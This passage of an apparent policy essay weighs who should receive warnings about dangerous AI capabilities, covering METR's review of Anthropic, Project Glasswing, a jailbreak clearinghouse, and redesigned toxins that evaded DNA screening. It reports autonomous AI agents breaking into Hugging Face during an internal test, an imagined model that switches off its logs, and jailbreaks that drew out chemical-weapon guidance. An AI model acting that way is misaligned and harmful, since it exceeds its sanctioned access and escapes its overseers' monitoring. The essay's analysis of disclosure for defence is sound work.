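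METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. Lorica adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. The bottom of the range, 1.1, would mean hardly any acceleration, so the estimate of two depends on METR's judgement about how to read the data as well as on the measurement.

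*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public Risk Report in August acknowledged that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". But the private version, which METR read, put the central estimate just below two. It said this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

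This small difference matters because two is the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is crossed when the company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed this early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, read the published assessment and thought Anthropic had crossed it.

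On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR doesn't deserve all the credit for this announcement, because Anthropic had told investors the week before that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Still, only someone who had read both versions of the August report could have told the public how they differed. A government official might have noticed the differences too, but would have had to be free to publish them.

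METR could publish its conclusions freely, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could accelerate other developers. This is reasonable, since publishing research methods could speed up the race that the assessment warned about, but the redactions leave readers unable to check whether the true figure is nearer 1.1 or 2.9. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

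This investigation began two months before Anthropic announced the employee-like access, and METR did not have unrestricted use of internal systems or unreleased models. It is therefore only a partial guide to what the October agreement will produce.

### Reporting to NASA instead of the regulator

The best-known case for sending reports to a body that can't punish comes from aviation. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their approach clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

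The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which had aviation expertise but no power over pilots, to receive the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has run this way since 1976.

A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong, with contact details on a detachable strip. NASA's analysts can call the person with questions, then return the strip and remove identifying details from the report. The FAA's rules bar it from using these reports to punish anyone, except where they concern accidents or crimes, which fall outside the scheme. Someone who reports a violation within ten days can also usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of it another way, provided the violation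 was accidental.

NASA now receives around 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million in total. When a report reveals a hazard, such as a confusing chart, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can correct it, but can't order them to do so.

Much of this depends on how many people and incidents a reporting system covers. Hundreds of thousands of people fly, guide or repair aircraft, so NASA can keep a pilot's identity hidden and look for patterns across thousands of small mistakes. Only a few companies build frontier models, so a report about a model that breaks into every major browser would identify its developer even with the name removed. There may also never be enough such reports to reveal a pattern.

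The protection from punishment is also poorly suited to AI developers. Pilots value it because the FAA can otherwise take away their licences. A frontier developer in the United States doesn't need a licence, so the government has less to offer in exchange for candour. It could promise not to use a report in a lawsuit or an investigation, but a company that understood a danger and released the model anyway would be more like a pilot who broke the rules deliberately than one who misread a chart.

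The arrangement suits individual employees better. A researcher who thinks the company has ignored a finding is in a similar position to the pilot, with a career at risk and no power over the outcome. But perhaps only a dozen colleagues will have seen that finding, so even a careful recipient might struggle to keep the researcher anonymous. NASA's example also shows that a recipient can be independent of the regulator but still part of the government.

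### A clearinghouse for ways round safeguards

Once a model is public, people outside the company also find problems that should be reported. The model's safeguards may be the only thing preventing users from reaching a dangerous capability the developer found months earlier, and a jailbreak can remove them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that people who find jailbreaks have almost no safe way to report them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete route for doing so. For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, both companies require the finder to sign an indefinite confidentiality agreement, and they grade the reports themselves.

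Other developers offer less. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the safety address of SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a jailbreak that worked for many kinds of harmful request. He attached redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

The clearinghouse that the two propose would be independent of the developers and separate from the Treasury's, which handles flaws in ordinary software. It would work in four stages:

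1. It accepts reports all year round, after checking who the finders are.
2. It grades each one on a published scale, with outside specialists to judge whether an answer about, say, a pathogen is really dangerous.
3. It notifies every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, sets a limited embargo, and helps developers share data for training their filters.
4. When the embargo ends, it pays the finder from a fund provided by the developers, helps with publication, and releases statistics on how often jailbreaks occur and how long each company takes to fix them.

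The third stage addresses a problem that embedded assessors can't solve alone. One jailbreak may work on several companies' models, but an assessor under contract to one developer, or a finder who has signed a company's confidentiality agreement, may not be free to warn the others. The clearinghouse could also stop a company from quietly marking a serious report as trivial, because the company would no longer grade the reports.

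Part of the system for reporting to independent monitors already exists. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI vulnerabilities to CERT/CC. The tool still depends on developers choosing to respond.

The proposal covers released models, in which outsiders can find jailbreaks. Outsiders can't test a model they don't know exists, so extending the proposal to unreleased models would require reports from developers or embedded assessors, as well as a wider definition. A clearinghouse that received these reports would have an advantage over any single assessor because it could see, for example, that three companies had reached the same capability within a few weeks. Persuading one of them to hold back would then give defenders little extra time, and they would need to hurry.

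### A warning without the power to act

None of these bodies can order a hospital to install a patch or a developer to postpone a release. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a real check because it has too few staff and too many ties to Anthropic, and because Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has granted. On this view, Amodei's comparison with banking is misleading, because the supervisors inside a bank work for a regulator with legal powers over it, and the bank can't remove them for being critical.

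Supporters of monitors can reply that publicity itself puts some pressure on developers. METR's estimate that Anthropic was developing its models about twice as fast reached American television audiences the day it appeared, through Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). NPR reported that the estimate had raised concern in the field about AI building its own successors, and that some people were calling for new regulation. A company that ended its agreement with a monitor after a critical report would also have to explain why.

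Publicity works slowly, however. METR's November review covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, sixteen weeks earlier. A report on Mythos Preview that took sixteen weeks from the start of internal use would have appeared in mid-June, after Fable 5 was on general release. But if the capability is a cyber one, publishing early alerts attackers before anyone has repaired the software. Publicity is better suited to correcting a misleading account of risk than to stopping an imminent release.

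If a danger were urgent, the monitor would have to alert someone with the legal power to act. The US government has shown that it can act quickly. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it shut down access to Fable 5 within days of the launch because of an alleged jailbreak that let users get help with hacking. Anthropic later opened a channel for people to report such jailbreaks without signing a confidentiality agreement, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute to outside pressure. They want every developer's agreement with testers to include an exception for notifying the government.

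An exception gives the tester a right to speak, but a duty would require it to speak even when it would rather keep quiet to protect its access. Some of the practical connections already exist, since METR works with the AI Security Institute, a British government body, and gives technical help to the European AI Office.

But a monitor that had to pass everything on would lose much of its appeal to developers, who would treat telling METR as telling the government. NASA avoids this by passing on hazards without naming who reported them, but a monitor of a handful of companies can't keep its source anonymous. Developers would be more candid if the monitor had to report only severe and imminent dangers, such as a model that can break into hospital systems and is weeks from release. Doubtful results and ordinary disagreements could stay between the monitor and the company.

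Legislators would probably have to impose such a duty. If it existed only in the monitor's contract, a developer could remove it when the contract came up for renewal, or decline to renew.

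## The case for telling those who would be harmed

A warning to a government agency or a monitor protects a hospital only if somebody passes it on. The developer could instead warn the affected parties directly. They can repair the systems an attacker would break into, because they own or maintain them, and they pay for the damage if no warning comes.

### The claim of those who bear the loss

Private organisations do most of the work of defending software. Microsoft's engineers fix Windows, and a few volunteers may maintain a piece of free software that thousands of products use. A hospital's technicians know which machines they can switch off for an update and which ones keep patients alive, but an official would have to ask them.

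Some evidence suggests that people repair their own systems faster when they have the tools to find the flaws themselves. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (May 2026) reported that customers had patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code. By then, the maintainers of open-source software, which anyone can use and modify, had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers who receive a report from outside.

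Fairness is another reason to warn those at risk. If a developer knows its model can break into a hospital's systems and says nothing, the hospital bears a risk it never agreed to and might have reduced. The hospital's claim to a warning doesn't depend on a government's priorities. Officials may have good reasons to attend to the power grid first, but the hospital will still lose its records if an attacker gets in.

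Defenders also have little time to act. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and that these companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. If that is right, defenders have only those months to make repairs before attackers have similar tools.

### Project Glasswing

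Anthropic acted on this view with Mythos Preview. Its launch document of 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven partners: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Cisco, Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks, so they learned of it well before the public. Anthropic had also been discussing the model's hacking abilities with US officials.

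The partners got access to the model, which is more useful to a defender than a capability report because it can search the defender's own code. They used it through servers run by Anthropic or a cloud company and never held the weights. By late May, about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

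Anthropic chose the partners. On 2 June, after consulting the existing partners, open-source maintainers and the US government, it announced that it would admit about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries once they met its security requirements. Anthropic said that a successful attack on any of these organisations' code could be catastrophic. It estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people for most of them.

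That test makes sense if the aim is to protect the most people through the fewest recipients, since one repair by Microsoft reaches everyone who installs the update. But almost no single hospital or local water company could pass it. Anthropic acknowledged that the first group had included few organisations from power, water, healthcare and communications. Those that joined in June did so eight weeks after the launch partners and only a week before Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, though with safeguards against hacking. Even 200 organisations is far fewer than the "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic thinks will need such tools.

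Most open-source maintainers received reports of flaws instead of access to the model. One of six outside security firms reproduces a suspected flaw, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the maintainer, according to Anthropic's *coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). Anthropic also sends some unchecked reports directly, including to maintainers who have asked for them. It publishes a hash of each finding, a code computed from the details that reveals nothing about them. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that nobody has altered them.

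Software maintainers currently have 90 days before Anthropic makes a flaw public. For reports sent from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* cuts this to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, with a possible 14-day extension if the maintainer is making progress. If a maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to involve an outside coordinator. Anthropic also promises to try to agree on a manageable pace before sending one project a large number of reports.

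### More warnings than repairs

Maintainers have not kept up with the flaws reported to them. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws as it stood on 2 November. It listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers (Poireault, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026). Garrity's own article, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwhelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026), adds that Anthropic had found nearly 12,000 more suspected flaws since September but recorded only 15 more fixes.

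The figure of 217 understates the number of repairs. In *Glasswing* (2026), the German site KIberblick points out that it covers only flaws with the status "fixed" in the ledger, and compares it with Anthropic's dashboard, which lists 629 reported flaws that maintainers have patched. Neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and repaired in their own products.

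| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The May figures for reports and patches come from Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list.

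Garrity also reads too much into the roughly 1,650 entries that Anthropic marked as duplicates, which he takes as a sign that other people found and fixed the flaws while the reports waited. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a second entry for a flaw already on Anthropic's own list, so the number mainly reflects double counting. Many of the reports were probably also recent. The ledger grew from 2,736 entries on 8 September to 7,349 on 2 November, so many maintainers may still have been within their 90 days.

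But even by Anthropic's count, about 4,460 reported flaws had no known patch. In May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches, which took two weeks on average for a serious flaw. Checking was also slow, and by October people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 suspected flaws, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The opt-in service lets maintainers receive findings that no person has checked. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page recommends it for projects that can already keep up with verified reports, and acknowledges that many can't.

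Poor warnings use up the same people's time. Of 34 reports that Anthropic sent to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, the maintainers decided that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, and they had yet to assess the other nine. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because of what KIberblick describes as an avalanche of reports from all sources. Too many private warnings can therefore lead a project to give up the privacy that coordinated disclosure depends on.

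AI may eventually do more of the repair work, and many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview to write patches. But *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, found that ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rarely produced a complete repair for six complicated flaws. The models often blocked only some of the routes an attacker could take, or wrote code that passed the tests but left the cause in place. Stronger models have appeared since. The experiment covered only those six flaws, so it is weak evidence of how well models repair simple ones.

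Anthropic still had reason to warn maintainers, because an attacker with a similar model could find the same flaws whether or not the maintainers had heard of them. But a warning is much less useful to someone who can't act on it, and the shorter deadlines of 2027 could make the problem worse by making flaws public before an overstretched volunteer has reached them. Maintainers would gain more from fewer reports, with the most serious flaws first and a tested patch attached. They also need money, but Anthropic committed only $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations, compared with up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview.

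### HAWK and the advantage of warning early

Telling the affected party worked better in the case of HAWK, a digital signature scheme. For example, signature schemes let a browser confirm that a website is genuine. Researchers at Leiden University, the Dutch research institute CWI and elsewhere had designed HAWK to resist future quantum computers. *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, from the US standards body NIST, listed HAWK among the schemes NIST was still considering, and nobody had put it into use.

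HAWK's security depended on disguising a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Mythos Preview, working with one Anthropic researcher, found a symmetry in this lattice that earlier attacks had not used. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that this took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The expected computation needed to recover a secret key from HAWK-256, the smallest version, fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic's program needed about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The larger versions remained impractical to attack, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to regain its intended security, which removed much of its appeal.

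Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June. It also gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. On 28 July, it published the attack and announced it on NIST's public mailing list. A cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours, and the designers withdrew HAWK roughly 17 hours after the announcement, according to Qtonic Quantum (2026). They could decide that quickly because Anthropic had given them at least four weeks to study the attack.

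Longer secrecy would probably have gained little. The cryptographer Daan van Gent had been working on a similar attack with a colleague and believes they were only one small step away. A person reached similar results later that week, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

An attack on a widely used scheme would be much harder to handle. HAWK's designers could withdraw it without breaking any websites. If the attack had broken the signatures that banks and browsers rely on, software makers would have had to agree on a replacement and get it onto billions of devices. Meanwhile, anyone who had read the paper could have forged signatures that devices still using the old scheme would accept. There would also have been far too many affected parties to tell in confidence.

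Anthropic's second result that day was an attack on AES, a widely used cipher. It worked only on a weakened version with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling, so users had nothing to repair. Anthropic left open what researchers should do if a model found an attack that threatened systems already in use. *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that researchers have since had to face that question.

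### Who heard about the Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face, the victim of the July break-in, was the first to tell the public about it. On 16 July it disclosed that it had detected a breach carried out by an autonomous AI agent. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own and had been running in an internal test. They used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased OpenAI model.

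Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, give this timeline, but list how quickly OpenAI alerted the affected parties among the questions still open that month. They argue that OpenAI may have had no duty to report the breach under the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Those laws require developers to report "critical safety incidents", which they define in four ways. Three require actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth has several conditions, and all of them must hold:

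- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring.
- It did so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour.
- The way it did so showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

The second condition may hold, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to see whether a model would attack a real company. It is less clear whether the agents deceived OpenAI, because nobody outside the company knew if they had tried to hide what they were doing. Arnold and Llerena think the last condition would be the hardest to meet, since the breach caused no injuries and only limited financial loss.

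Even where these laws apply, they require little more than a date and a short summary, and the report goes to a state agency, so a hacked company can't rely on them for a warning. Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion, but two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into didn't know about it until Anthropic searched its own records and chose to tell them. An organisation that doesn't know about a breach can't ask about it, which is a strong argument for a separate duty to notify the victim.

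Arnold and Llerena want developers to report unexpected events that reveal advanced hacking or biological capabilities, or a security failure, even if nobody has been hurt. If a full report would distract from stopping the damage, the developer could send a brief notice first. Arnold and Llerena would also let the government share what it learns with vulnerable companies and, where appropriate, the public.

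### Telling everyone

In October 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst, proposed in *Time* magazine that a frontier developer should inform the public when it first observes a major new capability. The developer's own safety policy would define which capabilities count. They also called for legal protection for whistleblowers, and for companies to publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow and their arguments for why the models are safe.

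Public disclosure treats everyone as an affected party. People who may lose their jobs, savings or lives because of a new model can't influence the decision to release it if they don't know it exists. Publication also reaches organisations that no developer would think to notify. Anthropic reported in May that Project Glasswing had led many organisations outside the project to search their own code with models already on the market. Companies and governments also can't easily ignore an awkward finding once the public knows about it.

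More people can check a public account, too. Arnold and Llerena note that many of the best questions about the Hugging Face breach came from people outside government, including academics, sceptics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors. Far fewer people could have questioned a confidential report to one agency.

Parts of the 2024 proposal have become law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to release a transparency report with each new frontier model. It also protects employees who report catastrophic risks. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* explains that California, New York and the European Union's code of practice now also call for reports on the risks of using models inside the company. But regulators receive the fullest version of those reports, and some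 of the evidence, such as signs of an insider threat, is meant mainly to be submitted confidentially. OpenAI and Anthropic publish the principles they train their models to follow, though no American law requires them to.

Disclosing a dangerous capability when it is first observed, the central request, remains voluntary. OpenAI came close to doing this with Astra, telling the public within a day of concluding that it couldn't rule out a critical hacking capability. Anthropic's employees had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. Both companies made their announcements before general release, which shows that early publication is possible, but a developer could still choose to wait.

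Alerting attackers to AI's hacking ability in general now seems to do fairly little harm. Anthropic notes that language models went from finding under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, a public benchmark, at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, so anyone following the field could see that they were improving quickly. News of an unexpected route to a biological weapon could do much more harm, even without technical details, because a malicious group would learn where to look.

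### Leaks, large firms and dangers nobody can patch

Secrets become harder to keep as more people learn them. If each recipient had an independent 1% chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39% with 50 recipients and 87% with 200. The real chances are unknown. Coordinated disclosure avoids much of this problem by telling each maintainer only about its own software, so a leak exposes only that project's flaws. Sharing access to the model is riskier, because a dishonest employee of any partner could use it to search for flaws in other organizations' systems.

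A patch also leaks information, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. Anthropic's policy in 2026 has been to wait around 45 days after a patch before publishing the details, and for flaws reported from January 2027 it will generally wait 30 days. Under either policy, a hospital that takes three months to install an update would still be vulnerable when the details are published.

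The complaint that early access favours large firms has some merit. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners, so all three gained access that their competitors lacked. Amazon and Google are also investors in Anthropic. These facts don't show that Anthropic chose badly, because the partners' software and services protect many people. But Anthropic had to decide between its own business partners and strangers, and no outsider could review its choices. Anthropic itself suggested at the launch that an independent body might be better suited to run this work in the medium term. Under Executive Order 14409, the government can help choose the trusted partners, but only if the developer takes part.

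The case is weakest for biological dangers. Suppose the developer of the imagined model told the public that the model had helped biologists plan work with a dangerous virus. Everyone would be at risk, but hardly anyone could protect themselves. The information would be most useful to specialists, such as vaccine researchers and the companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA. Ordinary people could still press for a delay or a new law, and some would want to know simply because their lives were at stake. Those are good reasons to tell the public that the danger exists, but they don't require the developer to publish the trial's methods.

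If developers warned only the maintainers of vulnerable software, they could also easily fail to warn anyone about the imagined model that switches off its logs, because no flaw in anyone else's product is involved. But every company planning to let the model work on its systems is at risk. Unlike people facing a virus, these companies can protect themselves simply by keeping the model away from patient records or payments until the developer has found the cause.

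## The case for giving each recipient a different part

A hospital deciding whether to give the imagined model access to its patient records needs to know that the model sometimes switches off its logs. It does not need a working attack on a browser. The browser's maker needs that attack but not the virus trial, which matters a great deal to the health department. A developer could split a capability report and send the parts to different recipients on different days. On this view, the developer and the authorities have to settle who gets which part, when, and for what purpose, but nobody has to choose between the government, monitors and affected parties.

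Two groups of researchers developed versions of this approach in 2024. Kolt and colleagues divided the information by subject, and O'Brien and colleagues designed a process for getting it to whoever could reduce the harm.

### Dividing the report by subject

Kolt and colleagues sort what a developer knows into three categories. "Development and deployment" covers how the company trains its models, which training runs it has planned and what people use the models for. Only governments would receive this information. "Risks and harms" covers safety tests, incidents, near misses and evidence of dangerous capabilities. "Mitigations" covers the model's safeguards and the company's security. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive both of these categories.

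A rival developer gets the shared material only if it contributes reports of its own, which gives companies a reason to join. The independent experts come from universities and civil society, and they also advise the government on what developers should report. They need good information security, knowledge that officials lack, and a habit of looking for ways someone could abuse a system.

The paper's two appendices apply the division to hacking and biology.

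| Subject | Government only | Government, other developers and independent experts |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Training data and hardware, data centre locations, known flaws in the developer's own software, and whether the model is meant for attack or defence | Evidence that the model can find and exploit flaws, write malware, deceive people, break encryption or copy itself; reports of stolen weights; the developer's access controls |
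| Biosecurity | Biological training data, methods for improving particular biological skills, tests of general laboratory knowledge, and the intended users | Tests of whether the model can help someone choose, obtain, make or weaponise a dangerous agent; how the testers ran them; records of misuse; filters and customer checks |

This division protects trade secrets better than it prevents misuse. A rival couldn't see which biology papers a developer had used in training, but it could see evidence that the model helps people make a pathogen, along with the tools and extra training that testers used to draw out that ability. A thief would probably find the evidence and testing methods more useful than the list of papers.

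Kolt and colleagues allow for some differences in what each recipient sees. A developer could show a dangerous capability to only some of the participating government bodies, so that a biosecurity agency would see the virus trial and a trade regulator wouldn't. It could also remove its name from the versions that rivals and experts read, although the tests might still reveal its identity. The categories also overlap, since a technique for making a model follow instructions is both a safeguard and a commercial advantage. Kolt and colleagues don't specify exactly where one category ends and the other begins.

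The scheme also needs companies to take part. If it were voluntary, developers might pay a deposit when they joined and get it back in instalments while they reported in good faith. If it were compulsory, the law could shield companies from liability for what they disclosed and punish careless or deliberate misreporting.

Hospitals, software makers and DNA companies aren't among the recipients. The scheme is meant to improve policy and the developers' own safety practices, so these organisations would hear about a danger only if a recipient decided to tell them.

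### From finder to defender

O'Brien and colleagues start from the defenders and work out how a report would reach them. The finder may be the developer, an evaluator under contract, an outside researcher or a government tester. The finder reports to a central coordinator and, if the developer doesn't already know, to the developer. O'Brien and colleagues say Congress should set a deadline but don't choose one. They point to a 2022 law that gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a serious cyber incident.

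The coordinator then decides how urgent the report is. O'Brien and colleagues suggest adapting a method that CISA uses for software flaws. CISA's staff consider factors such as how easily an attacker could automate an attack and how badly the public would suffer. They then choose an action, such as "track", "attend" or "act". A similar agreed scale for capabilities would also help a company's employees judge what they have to report.

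Next, the coordinator sends the report to a standing working group for that kind of danger. CISA would lead on hacking, the health department on biological weapons, and the National Nuclear Security Administration on nuclear and radiological weapons. A team inside the coordinator would lead on models that act on their own. The working group checks the finding and brings in companies and outside specialists where it needs them. If hundreds of people could die, the President and the National Security Council should also hear about it.

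Finally, the defenders act. Security firms can use the model to find and repair flaws, DNA companies can improve their screening, and companies that rent out computing power can refuse to run a dangerous model. These measures have to be in place before attackers both know about the capability and have a model that has it. The sequence is meant to give defenders as much time as possible before then.

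O'Brien and colleagues considered four government homes for the coordinator:

- The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, already received developers' reports under the 2023 executive order and knew the chip industry.
- The US AI Safety Institute had expertise in AI safety. It was also part of NIST, which isn't a regulator, so companies might have been more willing to talk to it.
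- CISA had experience of sharing threats with private companies, and its parent department covers both cyber and biological dangers.
- The Department of Energy had classified testing facilities and links to nuclear specialists.

They didn't choose between them. They also considered a body outside government, similar to CERT/CC, which could start work without new legislation and might hire more easily. They preferred a government office because the reports would bear on national security and need strong protection. They estimated the office would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports.

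The 2023 reporting duty has since ended, and the newer channels, the Treasury's clearinghouse and FLARE-AI, are meant for flaws.

### Redesigned toxins and DNA screening

In June 2024, O'Brien and colleagues published a scenario to show how their system would handle biology. In it, an AI tool designs products that DNA companies' screening software can't recognise as dangerous. Two Microsoft researchers had found a real problem of this kind eight months earlier, and by June they were close to telling the whole industry about it.

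Companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer has asked for part of a known toxin or pathogen. In autumn 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used freely available AI tools to redesign ricin, a potent toxin, and the screening software failed to flag the new versions. Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025) describes the work as computer-based, so it did not establish how many of the redesigned proteins would be toxic.

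The first outsiders involved were two DNA makers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. Horvitz and Wittmann went directly to the companies' leaders and asked them to test the variants, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* (2025). They also showed the findings to a few trusted contacts, including some in government. At the workshop, Greg McKelvey, then biosecurity lead of the National Security Council, told them they probably shouldn't distribute the paper, according to The Tech (2025).

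Horvitz then brought in people who could write a fix, including Jacob Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, which makes screening software. Beal asked whom they could safely tell. The team reasoned that anyone with the skills and tools to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to be told. This rule is useful for choosing experts, because telling them adds little to what they could already do. It is less useful for deciding whether to tell a DNA company that couldn't repeat the experiment but still needs the fix.

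Around July 2024, the team told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that now has more than 40 members in ten countries. Members learned about the weakness, how the patches worked and where to get the updated software. In December 2024, the team publicly posted a first version of its paper that left out many of the details. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) published a fuller version, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, in the journal *Science* the following October.

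Wittmann recalled in a Microsoft Research podcast that all the major screening platforms had a patch within a week or two. But a patch that caught redesigned ricin might have missed other toxins, so the team widened the test to 72 proteins (62 toxins and ten proteins from viruses). They generated more than 75,000 variants, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*.

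Before the patches, results differed greatly between tools, and some flagged hardly any of the variants most likely to work. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, the first version of the team's paper, reported that the patched tools caught an average of 97% of those variants. With thousands of variants, the remaining 3% still gives an attacker many to try. A follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, gave four of the patched tools a harder test. Two passed without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades.

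Deciding what to publish took far longer than the repair, one and a half to two years by Wittmann's account. Some advisers wanted full disclosure so other scientists could check the work and build better defences, while others thought this would help attackers. The team left some sensitive details out of the paper it submitted, and the reviewers at *Science* asked for them.

The solution was to let a third party, the nonprofit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), control access to the sensitive material, which it holds in tiers. Tessa Alexanian, its technical lead, said in the Microsoft Research podcast that the team had asked whether publishing each item would make an attacker's work any easier. The team restricted the redesigned sequences, the records of which ones the software had caught, and the code.

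Researchers who want access give IBBIS their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Approved researchers sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality. Applicants who are refused get the reasons and can challenge them. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system permanently. The rules allow IBBIS to release material once it is no longer dangerous and provide for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

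The Microsoft case is good evidence that a divided report can work. DNA makers could protect themselves by installing a patch, without seeing the code that had evaded their software. But the conditions were unusually favourable. The fix took weeks, and many of the defenders already belonged to one consortium. Microsoft was also studying tools that other people had released, so it didn't have to delay a product of its own. A frontier developer with a launch date would find it harder to wait for a fix.

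The warning also did little about companies that don't screen their orders. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* notes that few companies have adopted full screening, partly because of the cost. If a careful company refuses an order, the customer can try a less careful one. Signatories of GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* want Congress to close this gap by making screening compulsory. No way of dividing the report would close it, because a company without screening software has nothing to patch.

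### A timetable for one cyber capability

Suppose the developer of the imagined model finishes its tests on 1 March and plans a general release in June. Suppose also that the United States has set up a coordinator and adopted the 72-hour deadline. The table shows how the developer might divide its report on the model's ability to break into hospital software.

| Recipient | What it receives | When | What it may do with it |
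|---|---|---|---|
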